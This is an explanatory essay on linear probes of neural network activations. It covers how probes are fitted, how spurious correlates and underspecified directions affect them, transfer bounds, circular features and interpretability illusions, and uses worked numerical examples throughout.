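# Why linear probes give only local explanations: training data, regions of activation space, and how far a probe can be trusted

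## What is a linear probe, and in what sense is its explanation local?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to detect a concept, such as whether a statement the network has just processed is true. The network itself does not change while the probe is trained. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method on image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared their probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. Researchers later applied the method to language models. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this work to Azaria and Mitchell, who in 2023 trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones, and to the later finding that such probes do poorly even on simple negations. A probe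 can work very well on data like its training data and badly on data that differs only slightly, so its explanation of the network is local to that extent.

### Activations and activation space

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token, and the next layer computes new lists from those. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 family, gives 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token for the 70-billion-parameter size, which is also the size of Llama-3.3-70B. An activation is then a point in a space with one dimension per number, so every layer of this model has an activation space of 8,192 dimensions, and a text of twenty tokens produces twenty points in each of them. The geometry works as it does in three dimensions,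 with distances between points and vectors that give directions. A linear probe is a flat surface that cuts an activation space in two.

A flat cut can work because a network's layers rearrange information into a form that a simple classifier can use. A linear probe measures how far this rearrangement has gone. Alain and Bengio observe that a network never adds information about its input as it processes it. They compare a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the photograph helps a person see the danger and escape. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the error of their probes on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, with one slight increase along the way.

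### How researchers build a probe

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect requests where a bad answer could do real harm. They had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes requests, and threw out examples in which a word like "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label. They ran the rest through Llama-3.3-70B, recorded the activations at layer 31, and fitted the probe's weights to the labels. They then used the probe to score conversations from other datasets. Most probing studies follow these four steps (collect labelled inputs, record activations, fit, score), but the details vary. A long request has many tokens, each with its own activation, so McKenzie and colleagues tried several ways of pooling the activations. Using only the last token did consistently poorly, probably because the stakes often depend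 on the whole conversation. For short statements, the last token is a common choice. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses it, and holds back 30% of each dataset for testing.

The score that a linear probe gives to an activation h is

s(h) = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

The vector w is the probe's direction, and b shifts the threshold so that scores above zero count as positive. There are two standard ways to find w.

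Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and looks for the w and b that make the known labels as probable as possible. With y = 1 for positive examples and y = 0 for negative ones, the quantity to minimise, as *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) sets it out, is

−(1/N) Σ [ y log σ(w·h + b) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w·h + b)) ] + α‖w‖².

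The last term penalises large weights. This matters because the probe has 8,192 free weights, and with fewer examples than dimensions, a flat cut can almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. Alain and Bengio point out that the fitting problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum. The direction therefore depends on the data and the penalty, and hardly at all on luck in the optimisation.

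The difference of means is a cruder method. It averages the positive activations to get μ₊ and the negative ones to get μ₋, then sets w = μ₊ − μ₋. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this mass-mean probing. A natural threshold is the midpoint between the two means. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses this threshold on medical question answering, alongside a logistic probe. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) refines the method by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the covariance Σ, the matrix that records how much activations vary along each direction and how those variations are correlated. The resulting w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) puts less weight on directions in which activations vary widely within each class.

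These methods can return different directions from the same data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that logistic regression uses every training activation, not just the two class averages, so it can separate the classes better when the line between the averages is not the best direction for separating them.

### One score by hand

Take a toy model whose activations have three numbers, and four training statements. The two true ones produce (3, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2), with mean (2, 0, 1). The two false ones produce (0, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 1), with mean (0, 1, 1). The difference of means is w = (2, −1, 0). At the midpoint (1, 0.5, 1) the product w·h is 2 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, so b = −1.5 puts the threshold there. Now a new statement produces h = (1.5, 0.5, 4). Its score is

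2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 4 − 1.5 = 1,

which is above zero, so the probe classifies the statement as true. (Had logistic regression produced these weights, the probability would be σ(1), about 0.73.)

Both classes had the same average for the third number, so w gives it no weight, and the score would be 1 whether that number was 4 or −400. But in training, the third number only ranged from 0 to 2. The formula still gives a score when it is 4, although the four examples provide no evidence about whether truth still follows the first two numbers there.

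### AUROC

Accuracy depends on the threshold, so many studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three true statements score 3, 1 and −1, and two false ones score −0.5 and −2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If every score rises by 10 and the threshold stays at 0, the AUROC is still 0.83, but the probe labels every statement true and its accuracy drops from four in five to three in five. AUROC depends on the direction w but not on b, so it doesn't detect this kind of shift, which is a common way for a probe to fail on new data.

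A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Below 0.5, the probe ranks false statements above true ones more often than not. At 0.1, the true statement ranks higher in only one pair out of ten, and flipping the sign of w would raise the value to 0.9. The direction still carries information about the concept, but with the opposite sign from training. This is worse than 0.5 for someone who relies on the probe and has no labels to check it against, because they can't tell that the sign needs flipping.

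The choice of pairs matters too. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which looks for signs that a model's answer is correct, compares passing attempts only with failing attempts at the same problem, so telling easy problems from hard ones does not improve a probe's score.

### Three claims that a good score invites

If a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on held-out data, one can at least conclude that the label is predictable from the activations. Even this needs a comparison before it tells us much about the model. Alain and Bengio probed a digit-recognition network before training, and its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, on how models rank competing instructions, argues that chance is the wrong baseline because a model that produces two different outcomes must encode the difference somewhere, so one should expect to find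 a good linear direction. The study instead compares its probes with a classifier that uses only surface features of the prompt. The best probe scored 0.97, which was 17 points above that baseline, compared with 47 points above chance.

A bolder conclusion is that the model uses the information, meaning that altering the information would change the model's output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews two experiments that give mixed evidence for this. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at tests of subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the activations, and found that removing a property can have little effect on the model's performance even when a probe can read that property easily. The direction that predicts best also may not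 be the one that most affects the output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the plain difference of means to trace causes inside the model, on the grounds that this direction is more causally involved in outputs than a logistic probe's direction, but uses a covariance-corrected direction to measure accuracy.

People also say that the model *represents* the concept, which is the hardest claim to define precisely. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding argues that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. In her example of misrepresentation, a model takes "waltzes" for a verb in "John danced waltzes across the room" and therefore rejects the sentence. By this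 definition, a probe's accuracy alone cannot establish representation, because it doesn't show that the system uses the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the requirement about error and objects that Harding ties representation to a single task, when it ought to help explain behaviour across many. This objection bears on locality, because Harding's claims about representation are relative both to a task and to the finite set of inputs over which she defines the pattern of activations.

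If a probe fails on new inputs, neither the modest claim nor the bolder claims about its direction hold for those inputs. The model may still represent the concept there, along another direction.

### Three senses of "local"

In the explainability literature, "local" usually means *around one input*. The best-known local method is LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). LIME takes one input, makes many altered copies (for a text, by deleting words), records the classifier's prediction on each copy, and fits a small linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model describes how the classifier behaves near that input. Ribeiro and colleagues say explicitly that an explanation that is faithful there may not be faithful everywhere. A probe is not local in this sense, because researchers fit it once, on hundreds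 or thousands of inputs, and then apply the same w to every new input.

A probe's explanation can be local to *one data distribution*. The examples come from some population of inputs, perhaps short English sentences about cities, and both the direction the probe learns and its test score depend on that population. Belinkov's formal definition of probing performance includes the probing dataset as an argument, and he wrote in 2021 that few people had studied how the dataset's size and composition affect results.

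The explanation can also be local to *one region of activation space*. The training activations occupy part of the space, and the cut that separates the classes there may not separate them elsewhere, as with the third number in the toy example.

A probe's training data determine which w the fitting produces, and its region is the part of activation space where that w works. The two are easy to confuse because every set of inputs produces a cloud of points in activation space, but they don't always match. Statements about an unfamiliar subject might land among the training activations, in which case the probe also works on a subject that was never in its training data. A familiar sentence produces a different activation at its last token when different text precedes it, so an input that looks just like the training data can land somewhere new. Wang (2026) states both dependences together in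 a seminar talk, *Gluing Explanations in Projective Interpretability*, describing probing as a priori a local operation, trained on a subset of the data and valid for a region of activation space.

### The region of validity

A working definition follows from this. A local explanation by a probe consists of the probe (w, b) together with a set R of activations on which its error is at most a tolerance ε:

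P( the sign of w·h + b gives the wrong label | h lies in R ) ≤ ε.

R is then the probe's region of validity at tolerance ε. The idea has precedents in work on explaining single predictions. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) accepts a rule as an explanation only if the model's prediction stays the same on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs the rule covers. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) aims to bound the region in which an explanation is faithful.

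One has to describe R without looking at the probe's mistakes, for instance as the layer-31 activations of a certain kind of sentence, or as all points within some distance of the training activations. Otherwise, one could always make the error zero by letting R contain exactly the activations that the probe classifies correctly, which explains nothing. The error is also an average, so at ε = 0.05 the probe could be wrong on every activation in a part of R that holds 4% of its activations. A larger R also tends to require a larger ε. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, expect the error of LIME-style explanations to grow as the neighbourhood widens, because the simple function has to extrapolate farther, and a probe's error should grow with R in much the same way.

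A probe is global only if R covers every activation that the model can produce at that layer. A model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context length can produce only finitely many activations, which is less than the whole space but still far too many to check. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ texts of just ten tokens. Anyone who calls a probe global therefore needs an argument that the untested activations resemble the tested ones.

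## How does the training data decide which direction a probe finds?

For linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a linear probe, a short derivation shows which features of the training data fix w and b. Suppose that the activations of positive examples form a normal (bell-shaped) cloud around their mean μ₊, that those of negative examples do the same around μ₋, and that both clouds have the same covariance Σ. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds that an activation h belongs to a positive example are

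−½(h − μ₊)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ₊) + ½(h − μ₋)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ₋).

When one multiplies this out, the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h appears once with each sign and cancels. What remains is w·h + b, with

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) and b = −½ w·(μ₊ + μ₋).

The direction w is the covariance-corrected difference of means from the previous section. It is determined by two means and a covariance matrix, all averages over the training sample. A sample with different averages gives a different direction, even for the same network and concept. Logistic regression doesn't assume that the activations in each class are normally distributed, but if they are, and the classes have equal covariance, it approaches the same w as the sample grows.

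The factor Σ⁻¹ can put weight on a coordinate that has nothing to do with the concept. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, let h₁ = t + e, where e is noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and let h₂ be almost exactly e. The difference of means points along h₁ alone, but the corrected direction is close to (1, −1), because subtracting h₂ removes the noise. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls a probe's direction a *filter*, the direction that makes the concept easiest to read, and the difference of means a *pattern*, the direction along which activations move when the concept changes. The filter in this example relies on the two coordinates sharing their noise, as they do in the training data. If the coordinates have independent noise of variance 1 on new data, the filter's accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 76%, below the 84% that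 h₁ alone would give.

### A worked example with a correlate

Now let c = ±1 be some other property of the input, and let the activation be

h₁ = t + noise, h₂ = 2c + noise,

with independent unit noise in each coordinate. The network records both properties, and c more strongly than t.

Suppose c = t on every training example. For a truth probe, c could be whether the statement lacks a negation. The class means are (1, 2) and (−1, −2) and the noise has identity covariance, so w is proportional to (1, 2). The score h₁ + 2h₂ then equals t + 4t = 5t plus noise of variance 1 + 4 = 5. The accuracy is Φ(5/√5) = 98.7%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

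If we apply the same probe where c = −t, the score becomes t − 4t = −3t plus the same noise, and accuracy falls to Φ(−3/√5) = 9.0%. The AUROC is about 0.03, so the ranking is almost perfectly inverted. The network has not changed, and h₁ still carries t exactly as before.

If c is instead independent of t in the training examples, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the variation of c adds to the spread within each class, raising the variance of h₂ to 4 + 1 = 5. So w is proportional to (1, 0), and accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1% whether c agrees with t or not. Where c = t, this is 14.6 points lower than the accuracy of the probe trained only on such examples. Someone who knows that c = t will hold wherever they use the probe should therefore prefer the one trained only on those examples.

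Real datasets usually fall in between. If c = t in 90% of each class, for example, the formula gives w proportional to (1, 0.66).

| Training data | Direction w | Accuracy where c = t | Accuracy where c = −t |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = t always | (1, 2) | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| c = t in 90% of examples | (1, 0.66) | 97.3% | 39.7% |
| c independent of t | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% |

One counterexample in ten lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points where c = t and raises it by about 31 where c = −t, which is an argument for collecting varied training data. Most of the gain comes from Σ⁻¹. Counterexamples increase the spread of h₂ within each class, so the correction gives h₂ less weight. The plain difference of means ignores this spread. On the same 90% data it gives the direction (1, 1.6), which is right only 12.2% of the time where c = −t. The correction is not always safer, however. *Shaping & Monitoring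 Models through their Internal Representations* reports the opposite ordering on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the kind of bird is correlated with the background. Results there improved steadily as the direction moved from the filter toward the pattern.

The example also shows that a probe can fail even in parts of activation space that its training data covers. If c = t, the log-odds that the activation (0, 2) comes from a true statement are 2×0 + 4×2 = 8, or about 3,000 to 1. If c = −t, they are −8. The same activation almost certainly comes from a true statement in one population and a false statement in the other, so no probe, linear or not, can be right about it in both. To describe where a probe is valid, we therefore have to specify which inputs the activations come from as well as their coordinates.

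### Correlates that the probe does not need

In this example the correlate helped, since h₁ alone gives only 84.1%. But a probe can use a correlate even when the concept is perfectly readable without it, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They gave the concept and the correlate separate coordinates, and assumed that the concept's coordinates alone classify every training example correctly. They then considered max-margin training, which chooses the flat cut farthest from the nearest training points. (Logistic regression without a penalty tends toward the same cut on data that a flat cut can separate.) If the correlate agrees with the label on the points nearest to the max-margin cut that uses only the concept's coordinates, the trained probe gives the correlate some weight.

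Suppose the first coordinate is the concept and the second is a correlate, with positive examples at (1, 0.5) and (3, −0.5) and negative ones at (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 0.5). A boundary that uses only the concept classifies all four correctly, and its nearest points are at distance 1. The boundary perpendicular to (1, 0.5) also classifies all four correctly, and its nearest points are about 1.12 away. Max-margin training therefore picks this tilted boundary. The correlate has the wrong sign in half the examples, but it still affects the result because it agrees with the label in the two examples nearest the boundary.

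The proof assumes a clean separation of coordinates that real networks may not have, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly on RoBERTa, a language model. They took classifiers that did not use a given concept and tried to erase the concept by repeatedly fitting a probe for it and projecting out the probe's direction. If the probes' directions had contained only the concept, the classifiers would have stayed accurate. On MultiNLI, where the task was to spot contradictions and the concept was the presence of negation words, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation between the two labels except zero. This drop alone is weak evidence, because enough projections erase everything. But on a synthetic dataset, accuracy fell faster when the correlation was stronger, which suggests that the probes' directions also contained the correlated feature.

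This weakens the removal experiments of Elazar and colleagues as a test of what a model uses. If erasing a property also damages whatever was correlated with it in the probe's training data, performance may drop even if the model doesn't use the property.

Kumar and colleagues also proposed a spuriousness score, which compares a probe with a clean probe trained only on examples that share one value of the correlate. The score is |1 − A/A*|, where A is the probe's accuracy on the examples where the correlation breaks and A* is the clean probe's accuracy on the same examples. A score of 0 means the correlate does no harm. In the two-coordinate example, holding c fixed gives a clean probe with w proportional to (1, 0), so the (1, 2) probe scores 1 − 0.090/0.841 = 0.89.

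Later work on images found the same weakness at larger scale. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe for an object such as a horse on ResNet-50 activations. They then collected images *without* horses that the probe wrongly classified as containing them, and used these as the positive examples for a second probe. Across 148 concepts, the second probes detected the real object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes, even though their training sets contained no examples of it. The two probes' directions had an average cosine of 0.62, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Some of that similarity is expected because the first probe selected the second one's training images. This selection is a less adequate explanation for the 74% accuracy, which was measured against the true labels. Visualisations indicated that the ordinary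 probe for cars responded to roads and vegetation. Similarly, for text, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, attribute the failure of probes for language learners' proficiency partly to the topics and languages of the training essays.

### Directions that the training data leave open

Correlates mislead a probe along directions in which the training activations vary, but the data don't constrain the probe's weights along directions in which the activations are constant. Suppose that v·h is a constant k for every training activation h. Replacing w with w + αv and b with b − αk leaves every training score unchanged for any α, so all these probes fit the training data equally well. They also give the same scores on held-out examples if v·h = k for those too. But for a new activation with v·h = k + 1, the score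 changes by α, which could be any number.

There are usually many such directions. A set of N activations can vary along at most N − 1 independent directions, so in a space of 8,192 dimensions, 200 training statements leave at least 7,993 directions along which the activations don't vary. The data can't determine the probe's weights in those directions, so something else has to. A penalty on large weights sets them to zero, which is a sensible convention but not evidence that the concept is absent from those directions. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* makes a similar choice in its covariance correction, keeping only the 200 of 2,304 directions along which activations vary most and giving the others no weight.

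This is a case of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applied the term to any training procedure that can return many predictors with equally good held-out performance, and showed in areas from medical imaging to language processing that such predictors can behave very differently in deployment. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) says this follows by definition, because the training objective measures error on the training distribution and so can't determine performance on another.

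Without a penalty, the direction a probe finds can depend even on the optimiser. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained on 100 images per concept, and a flat boundary could separate the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts. In that case, making a separating w longer always improves the logistic fit, so there is no finite best w. Stochastic gradient descent tends toward the max-margin direction, while the Adam optimiser arrives at significantly different solutions. The fitting problem is still convex, as Alain and Bengio observed, but convexity guarantees a stable solution only when a best w exists.

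Directions that vary a little can be worse than directions that don't vary at all. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied regression probes, which predict a number rather than a class. If one splits the activations into uncorrelated directions, the weight on a direction v is

weight = (covariance of v·h with the target) / (variance of v·h + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty. Even if v has no relation to the target, the covariance in a finite sample won't be exactly zero. Its typical size is σᵥσ_f/√n, where σᵥ and σ_f are the standard deviations of v·h and of the target. Without a penalty the weight is then about σ_f/(σᵥ√n), which grows without limit as σᵥ shrinks. With 8,000 examples and σ_f = 1, an irrelevant direction with σᵥ = 1 gets a weight of about 0.01, and one with σᵥ = 0.001 gets about 11.

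Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, with probes for the birth years of 8,000 named people. The unpenalised probe fitted the years best, with a mean squared error of 0.07 against 0.25 for a penalised one. But when they swapped the activation's component along the unpenalised probe's direction between two people, the model's prediction of the birth decade hardly changed. Swapping the component along the penalised probe's direction roughly halved the squared error between the prediction and the other person's decade. The swaps test which directions the model uses. They don't test whether a probe transfers to new data, and neither do the fits, which were scored on the data used to train the probes. The formula still implies a risk for transfer, because a weight of 11 on a direction along which the training activations barely vary produces a large error on any input whose activation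 varies more along it.

### One vision model, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, gave direct evidence that the choice of dataset changes an explanation while the model stays the same. They explained one scene-classification network twice, once with each of two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal.

They first described each scene class by the objects that best predicted the network's answer. For "hockey arena", these were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", dogs mattered with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Next they labelled 123 neurons with the objects that activate them most, and 60 got very different labels from the two datasets. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Finally they fitted a direction for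 each of 32 objects on each dataset. The directions detected their objects reasonably well, with a mean AUROC above 0.85, but the two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity below 0.1.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets explain this (dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images), and conclude that such explanations apply only to images from the same distribution as the probe dataset. This seems right for the scene descriptions and neuron labels, but the low cosines are weaker evidence than they look, because two probes could have a cosine near zero and still agree on every image. If the activations don't vary along v, then w and w + αv give every image the same score apart from a constant, even though a large α makes the two probes nearly perpendicular.

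Later work on language models measures agreement in a way that avoids this problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares two probes by

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / ( √(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B) ),

where Σ is the covariance of the data on which one wants to use the probe. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data, so directions that barely vary hardly count. There are a lot of those: the truth datasets in the study have fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, and the plain cosine for 56%. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) derives the near-linear relation and predicts that it will fail in some cases, for instance with unbalanced classes or when the reference direction is a plain difference of means. The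 measure does need a reference probe trained on the new data, and so labels for them. It helps to explain why a probe transferred, but someone without labels can't use it to certify one in advance.

### Can theory guarantee transfer?

The best-known attempt at a guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Call the training distribution S and the new one T, and let ε_S(p) and ε_T(p) be the error rates of a probe p on each. Leaving out a term for sampling error,

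ε_T(p) ≤ ε_S(p) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The first term is the error on data like the training data, which held-out examples estimate well. The divergence term ½ d(S, T) compares how often two probes disagree on S with how often they disagree on T, and takes the largest gap over all pairs of probes, so it can be computed without labels. The last term, λ (not the penalty from above), is the best joint error, meaning the smallest value of ε_S(p*) + ε_T(p*) that any single probe p* can reach.

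The proof starts from the fact that when p is wrong on an example from T, either p* is also wrong or the two probes disagree. Their disagreement rate on T is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than on S. Whenever they disagree on S, one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on S is at most the sum of their error rates there. Adding these limits together gives the bound. A large λ means that no single linear probe does well on both distributions, which can happen when a concept is curved or takes up several dimensions.

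In the two-coordinate example, where c = t in S and c = −t in T, we can compute every term of the bound. The best joint probe uses h₁ alone and errs 15.9% of the time on each distribution, so λ = 0.317. The divergence term is 0.652, the largest difference between S and T in how often two probes disagree. The probes that check the signs of h₁ and h₂ produce this difference, disagreeing on 17.4% of S and 82.6% of T. For the (1, 2) probe, the bound is 0.013 + 0.652 + 0.317 = 0.98, and the true error on T is 0.91. For the (1, 0) probe, the true error is only 0.159, but the bound is 0.159 + 0.652 + 0.317 = 1.13, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1.

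So the bound ranks the two probes in the wrong order. The divergence and λ are the same for every probe, so the bound is always lowest for the probe with the lowest error on the training distribution, which is the same criterion that produced (1, 2).

The terms are also hard to obtain outside a toy example. Estimating λ requires labels from T, and with enough of those, one can measure the probe's error on T directly. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) adds that λ is usually intractable to compute even for linear classifiers. The sampling term left out above is 4√((2D log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m), where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each distribution, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and D is the number of dimensions plus one for linear probes. In 8,192 dimensions, with a million examples from each distribution and δ = 0.05, this term alone is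 about 1.95.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, computed four bounds of this kind for image classifiers. All four exceeded 1 on both tasks, though some became informative when part of the training data was used to set a starting point for the analysis. But the tasks were favourable by design, because every new input could also have occurred in training and the same input had the same label probabilities in both distributions. Breitholtz and Johansson note that no statistical test can verify this condition on labels. In the two-coordinate example, the condition fails at (0, 2), and the unlabelled data would not reveal this.

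## Why can a direction that fits one region of activation space fail in another?

A probe can fail on new activations even if its training data contain no misleading correlate. It scores each activation h as w·h + b, which represents the concept by the same straight direction everywhere in activation space. If the concept follows a curve, or changes along different directions in different regions, the fitted w suits the region that the training activations occupy. Clean data from that region can't show where w stops working.

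### A concept on a circle

Suppose that a network stores an angle θ, measured in radians, as a position on a circle of radius 1:

h = (cos θ, sin θ).

Suppose h = (cos θ, sin θ), with no noise and no dependence on anything but θ. Someone trains a probe to predict θ from examples spread evenly on both sides of θ = 0. Near 0, cos θ stays close to 1 and sin θ is almost equal to θ, so the fit gives w = (0, 1) and b = 0, and the probe outputs sin θ.

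| True θ | Reading sin θ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 (30°) | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.85 (49°) | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 1.57 (90°) | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 2.36 (135°) | 0.71 | 1.65 |
| 3.14 (180°) | 0.00 | 3.14 |

If we tolerate an error of 0.1, the region of validity extends about 0.85 radians to either side of zero. The error is roughly θ³/6 for small angles, so halving the tolerance narrows the region by only about a fifth. Beyond 90° the reading falls as θ rises, so the probe puts angles in the wrong order. For example, it scores 135° lower than 90°.

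Training on a wider arc helps, but only to a limited extent. With w = (0, 1.24), the error stays within 0.1 for angles up to about 1.29 radians (74°). But every linear function of cos θ and sin θ has the form A cos(θ − φ) + b, which rises over one half of the circle and falls over the other, so no choice of weights gives a reading that rises all the way round.

A probe trained near 90° would have w = (−1, 0), which is perpendicular to the probe trained near 0°. Both are good probes for the same concept in the same network. Over the whole circle, activations vary equally in both coordinates, so the covariance-weighted cosine between the probes is also zero. Directions in which activations hardly vary therefore can't explain the zero cosine here, although they might explain the low cosines that Ramaswamy and colleagues found.

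Whether a single direction works everywhere on the circle depends on the question. The sign of sin θ is enough to determine whether θ lies between 0° and 180°, wherever θ is on the circle. If we place the seven days of the week around the circle in order, a flat cut can separate the weekend from the other five days because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, but no flat cut can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. Two linear probes, one for cos θ and one for sin θ, together recover θ everywhere, so the failure comes from using only one direction.

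### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for shapes like this in real models. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A place's location could split into two independent features, latitude and longitude. A circle doesn't split this way, because knowing cos θ leaves only two possible values for sin θ.

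To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and grouped similar dictionary directions. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some groups formed circles, with the days of the week or the months of the year in calendar order.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They trained a probe with two outputs to predict a day's position on the circle, overwrote that position with another day's, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation did. This is good evidence that the models use the circle for calendar arithmetic. (GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, so having the shape is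 no guarantee of using it.)

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) challenge the idea that the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases like "very late on Monday" move the activation toward Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved activations by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved them about as much as clock times did. When they pushed an activation halfway along the ring to the next day, the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push off the ring changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

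So the continuous θ in the worked example is an idealisation, at least for weekdays. A single direction still has the same problem, because seven points around a ring have no consistent order along any line. Gupta and colleagues also found that the preceding text moves all seven days together, so a probe's threshold can be wrong in a new context even if its direction is still right.

It is unclear how common such shapes are. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 directions by how irreducible they looked, and the groups for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They say they don't know why they found so few interpretable examples. Their method may have missed some, or there may not be many.

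Comparing a linear probe with a more flexible one can also reveal non-linear structure indirectly. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model had written anything, whether its most frequent answer out of five to a maths problem would be correct. On GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. A multilayer perceptron, a small neural network that can draw curved boundaries, reached 0.76 at high effort. They infer that the signal is still present but less linearly separable.

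I would not put much weight on this one comparison.

At medium effort, the multilayer perceptron did worse than the linear probe (0.67 against 0.70). When the target was the model's success rate over repeated attempts, the rank correlation at high effort was 0.40 for the linear probe and 0.11 for the perceptron. The model solved 92% of the problems at high effort, so there were few failures from which to estimate an AUROC.

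### One direction with several apparent meanings

A direction can also seem to change its meaning when no single concept is curved. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this while interpreting neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. A neuron in their study is one coordinate of the activation, so its value is the score of a probe whose w points along that axis. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model and looked at the ten highest-scoring sentences from each corpus.

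The sentences from Quora that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about what songs mean. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In online novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each corpus alone would have supported a different interpretation with apparent confidence. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron they annotated, and random directions were just as prone to this illusion of a single meaning.

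Their explanation is mostly geometric. The corpora occupy separate regions of activation space, and a linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together. A score fixes how far an activation lies along w but leaves the other 767 dimensions free. The highest-scoring Quora sentences therefore tend to come from one neighbourhood and the highest-scoring sentences in novels from another, and the theme of each neighbourhood looks like the meaning of w. (Annotators also sometimes saw patterns that weren't there. They found some in 14% of randomly chosen sets.)

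Bolukbasi and colleagues call a concept *global* if it becomes more common along some direction from any starting point. A *dataset-level* concept becomes more common along a direction only in the region that a particular dataset occupies. A *local* concept is a cluster with no associated direction. A probe for a dataset-level concept can be accurate throughout its own dataset but useless outside it.

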